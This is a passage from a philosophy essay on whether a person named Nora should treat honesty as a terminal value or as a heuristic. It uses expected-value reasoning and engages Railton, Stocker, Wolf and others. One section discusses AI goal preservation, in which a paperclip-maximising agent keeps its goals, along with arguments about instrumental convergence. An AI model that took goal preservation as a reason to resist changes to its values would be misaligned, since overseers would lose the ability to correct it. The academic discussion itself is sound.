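The answer changes when Nora's credence that honesty is a terminal value reaches 0.3, so she can have good reason to tell the truth even if she thinks honesty is probably only a heuristic.

The same method works if honesty may be partly a terminal value. Suppose she has credence 0.5 that honesty is worth nothing in itself, 0.3 that it is worth 4, and 0.2 that it is worth 10. On average it is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2, so she should tell the truth, though only by a narrow margin.

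She can also work out whether finding out more is worthwhile. Suppose her credence is 0.5 and she considers the earlier thought experiment about a harmless lie, with the same invented figures. There is a 75 per cent chance that her objection will survive, which would raise her credence to 0.6. She would then tell the truth, as she would have done anyway. There is a 25 per cent chance that it will vanish, which would lower her credence to 0.2. She would then lie and expect to gain 3 − 2 = 1. The thought experiment is therefore worth only 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 to her for a single lie, but 40 × 0.25 = 10 if the result settles what to do about 40 similar lies.

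This assumes that the 10 and the 3 are on the same scale, and that sparing herself an awkward evening is worth 3 to Nora whether or not honesty is one of her ends. With a credence of 0.4 that it is, the lie is worth 0.4 × (3 − 10) + 0.6 × 3 = −1. But someone might instead assume that Nora has the same total amount of concern either way. If honesty isn't one of her ends, she then has more concern left for everything else, and avoiding the evening might be worth 6. The lie would then be worth 0.4 × (3 − 10) + 0.6 × 6 = 0.8, so she should tell it. Nora may not be able to work out from her choices so far which assumption is correct.

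Philosophers disagree about a similar method for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, defends weighting each theory by one's credence in it, at least when the theories measure value on a common scale. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a rival view in 2014, that people should act on the theory they find most credible. If Nora did the equivalent with a credence of 0.4 that honesty is an end, she would lie, because honesty is more likely to be a heuristic. She would lie even if honesty were worth 1,000 to her as an end, which seems reckless. A defender could reply that figures like 1,000 are meaningless in comparisons between theories.

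Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the method for a different reason. They argue that what a person morally ought to do depends on what is right, not on how likely she thinks each moral view is. This objection has some force if Nora is unsure whether honesty *deserves* to be valued for itself, but much less if she is unsure whether she *does* value it for itself. Whether she does is a fact about her own mind, and weighting uncertain facts by their probability is ordinary prudence.

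### Two ways to be wrong

Nora could mistakenly keep a rule that no longer serves any purpose, or mistakenly discard something she cared about, and one of these mistakes may last longer than the other.

Suppose she gets ten chances a year to tell a harmless lie that would gain her 3. If honesty is an obsolete heuristic and she keeps it, she misses 30 a year. If honesty is one of her ends and she discards it, each lie gains her 3 but loses her 10, so she loses 70 a year. If both mistakes would last equally long, she should keep the rule when her credence that honesty is terminal is above 0.3, as before. But suppose she would correct the first mistake after two years, losing 60, and the second only after twenty, losing 1,400. The threshold then falls to 60 / 1,460, or about 0.04, so she should keep the rule even if she thinks it is very probably obsolete.

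Discarding a value by mistake is probably harder to undo, in most cases, than keeping one by mistake. Someone who follows a pointless rule can stop once she realises it is pointless, but someone who has stopped caring about honesty has lost her main reason to go back to it, and she may not think anything has gone wrong. Yudkowsky says that his ethical inhibitions have protected him from mistakes he didn't know he was making and left him in "a recoverable position". That is one person's account of himself, and nobody seems to have measured which mistake people reverse more easily.

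Keeping a value that may be a heuristic is sometimes a mistake. A man whose family taught him never to borrow money may turn down a loan that would have paid for medical school. Even if he drops the rule at fifty, he will find it hard to train as a doctor then. People can also keep a pointless rule for decades if they never test it.

Nora can tell a particular lie and still treat its dishonesty as a drawback, which is safer than keeping the rule in full or giving up the value. If the lie troubles her a month later, she still has the concern that would lead her back to honesty. Over many years the exceptions might wear that concern away, so this is safest when she makes few of them.

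### Juan and Linda

If Nora keeps asking whether each truth is useful, she may lose the directness that people like in an honest friend. Railton looked for a way to care about others directly while leaving one's life open to moral criticism.

Railton compares two husbands. John, who takes very good care of his wife Anne, explains that people should help each other when they are well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone does. Railton thinks Anne might be hurt to hear this, because she hoped he did it at least partly for her sake. Juan, asked why he does so much for his wife Linda, says he loves her. When a friend asks about needier people, Juan replies that the world is better for having close relationships like theirs, and that nobody could have one while always asking who needs help most.

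Juan acts out of love, and not usually in order to do what is right. But he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition on Juan's motives. It only limits when he will go on acting out of love.

Railton argues that Juan can value Linda for herself even if his commitment to her depends on something else. To deny this, he says, is to confuse the strength of a commitment with its structure. A parent can care about her husband and her child, each for his own sake, although she can put at most one of them first when their needs conflict. Railton also describes a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. His coach tells him to devote himself to the game, and he comes to enjoy it for its own sake. The player would have given up this approach if his play hadn't improved, but his love of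 tennis is real.

Nora could treat honesty the same way. She would tell her friends the truth because they are her friends, without calculating the effects, but she would reconsider if she saw her honesty doing serious harm. This approach would work whether honesty is a heuristic or a conditional terminal value for her, so she doesn't have to settle which it is.

Nora's honesty would sometimes lead her to make mistakes. Railton describes someone who learns to help at once in emergencies, because stopping to think would usually make things worse. Now and then he will do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. Railton says that the habit is worth having but that such an act is still wrong. So when Nora's honesty hurts someone for no good reason, she can regret what she did without deciding to become less honest.

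### Is a useful friend a friend?

The philosopher Michael Stocker argued in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976) that modern ethical theories can't give people the right motives. He thought that a good life needs harmony between what people value and what moves them to act, and that people moved by what these theories call valuable would fail to achieve it. In his best-known example, retold in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue ethics* (1998), a patient thanks a friend for visiting her in hospital, and the friend replies that it was nothing, since morality obviously required her to come.

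Susan Wolf, an American philosopher, made a related objection. She thought that valuing a friend means valuing him for more than his usefulness, so a person who treats her friends and family only as a means to the greatest good doesn't really value them. If the greatest good is her only end, she should also be willing to care about them less when that would do more good. For example, she ought to go on a meditation retreat that would weaken her love for her family and leave her free to help more strangers.

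These objections seem right about John and about anyone who sees her friends for the sake of the general good. They have less force against Juan, who acts for Linda's sake. But he isn't entirely safe from the retreat. He thinks close relationships usually make the world better, and if he became convinced that weakening his love for Linda would do more good, his principles would require him to weaken it.

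In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton misidentifies the problem. They think purer motives aren't enough, because the conditions governing a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. For example, two business partners may enjoy each other's company a great deal. But if one of them would stop seeing the other as soon as the firm closed, they are probably not close friends, even if he isn't thinking about the firm over dinner.

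Railton's best defence is that every commitment has conditions. He says that "contingency is not expendability", and that a critic has to show that Juan's particular conditions would ruin his marriage. Much then depends on the condition. Most people could accept a friend who would end the friendship if it did serious harm to others, but few would be happy with one who would end it whenever her evenings could do slightly more good elsewhere. Railton answers that people do more good overall if they don't give up their commitments for such small gains. That may well be true, but it makes how firmly they hold their commitments depend on a calculation, which is what Cocking and Oakley object to.

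Nora faces a milder version of this problem, since people don't mind being told the truth by someone who thinks truth is useful. But her friends might mind if she were honest *with them* only because it was useful, especially if honesty is part of what makes them friends.

### Is it irrational to give up an end?

Nora can give up honesty without changing any of her ends if it is a heuristic. But if she values honesty as an end, she might wonder whether a rational person could choose to stop caring about it.

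The usual answer is that she couldn't, or at least not often. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the machine considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, and so keep the one it has. AI researchers call this goal preservation, and many expect it of nearly any intelligent agent.

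Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. They argue that a person who abandons an end does not violate means-rationality, because she never fails to take a required means to an end she has at the time.

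In a LessWrong discussion also titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one of the paper's three authors defends its argument. The example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She didn't fail to pursue her goal on Monday, because nobody offered her any cake, and by Tuesday it was no longer her goal. The claim is fairly modest, since it allows that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it.

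A critic in the discussion replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue and needs two days to do it. If she doesn't press a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and the wall will never be blue. She knows this and decides not to press it. The critic says this decision is irrational, because when she makes it she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a necessary means to it. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that when the means is keeping the goal itself, losing the goal never makes an agent fail at a goal she still has. The critic answers that refusing a necessary means is already irrational, whether or not such a failure follows.

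The critic seems right about Marian, because she wants *the wall to be blue*, whatever she wants tomorrow. Southan and colleagues' view is more plausible for wants that matter only while they last. Someone who plans to have cake tomorrow usually wants it only if she still feels like it then. *To what degree do we have goals*, another LessWrong discussion, contains a useful test, which is whether one would press a button to remove a desire. One contributor wouldn't remove his desire for world peace, but if he craved heroin, he would gladly remove the craving and consider the problem solved.

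Suppose honesty is worth 10 to Nora for itself, and after giving it up she would tell one harmless lie that gains her 3. Giving up honesty is then worth 3 − 10 = −7 by her present values, but 3 by the values she would have afterward. If she always used her later values, though, she would do best to enter Forrester's machine, which makes people want whatever happens. Southan and colleagues don't recommend this; they say only that abandoning a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied. But Nora has little reason to ignore the 10 while she still cares about honesty.

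Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also supports part of the usual answer. Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose intrinsic desires were chosen at random, and found that instrumental rationality biases them towards keeping the desires they have. But a bias is weaker than a requirement, and keeping an end can sometimes make it harder to achieve. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity whenever people don't follow Kant's moral theory. People who cared only about the best results would then have reason to become Kantians, and even to erase their old view from human memory.

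Nora also can't use means-rationality to decide whether honesty deserves its 10. Raz argues in *Instrumental Rationality* that having a goal isn't in itself a reason to do anything, although worthwhile ends can affect a person's reasons. If he is right, Nora can't justify keeping honesty just by pointing out that it is one of her ends. She might reconsider whether it is worth caring about and conclude that it isn't. She would then be changing her ends for reasons about the ends themselves, which Southan and colleagues allow but Hume would not.

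Even if giving up honesty broke no rule of rationality, it might still be bad for Nora. In the LessWrong discussion, Southan's co-written argument includes the qualification that a person makes a mistake about her own good if she abandons a goal that makes her life go better. Nora might lose close friendships that depended on her honesty. She should be most suspicious of her reasons if she starts to doubt the value of honesty on the day she needs to tell a lie.
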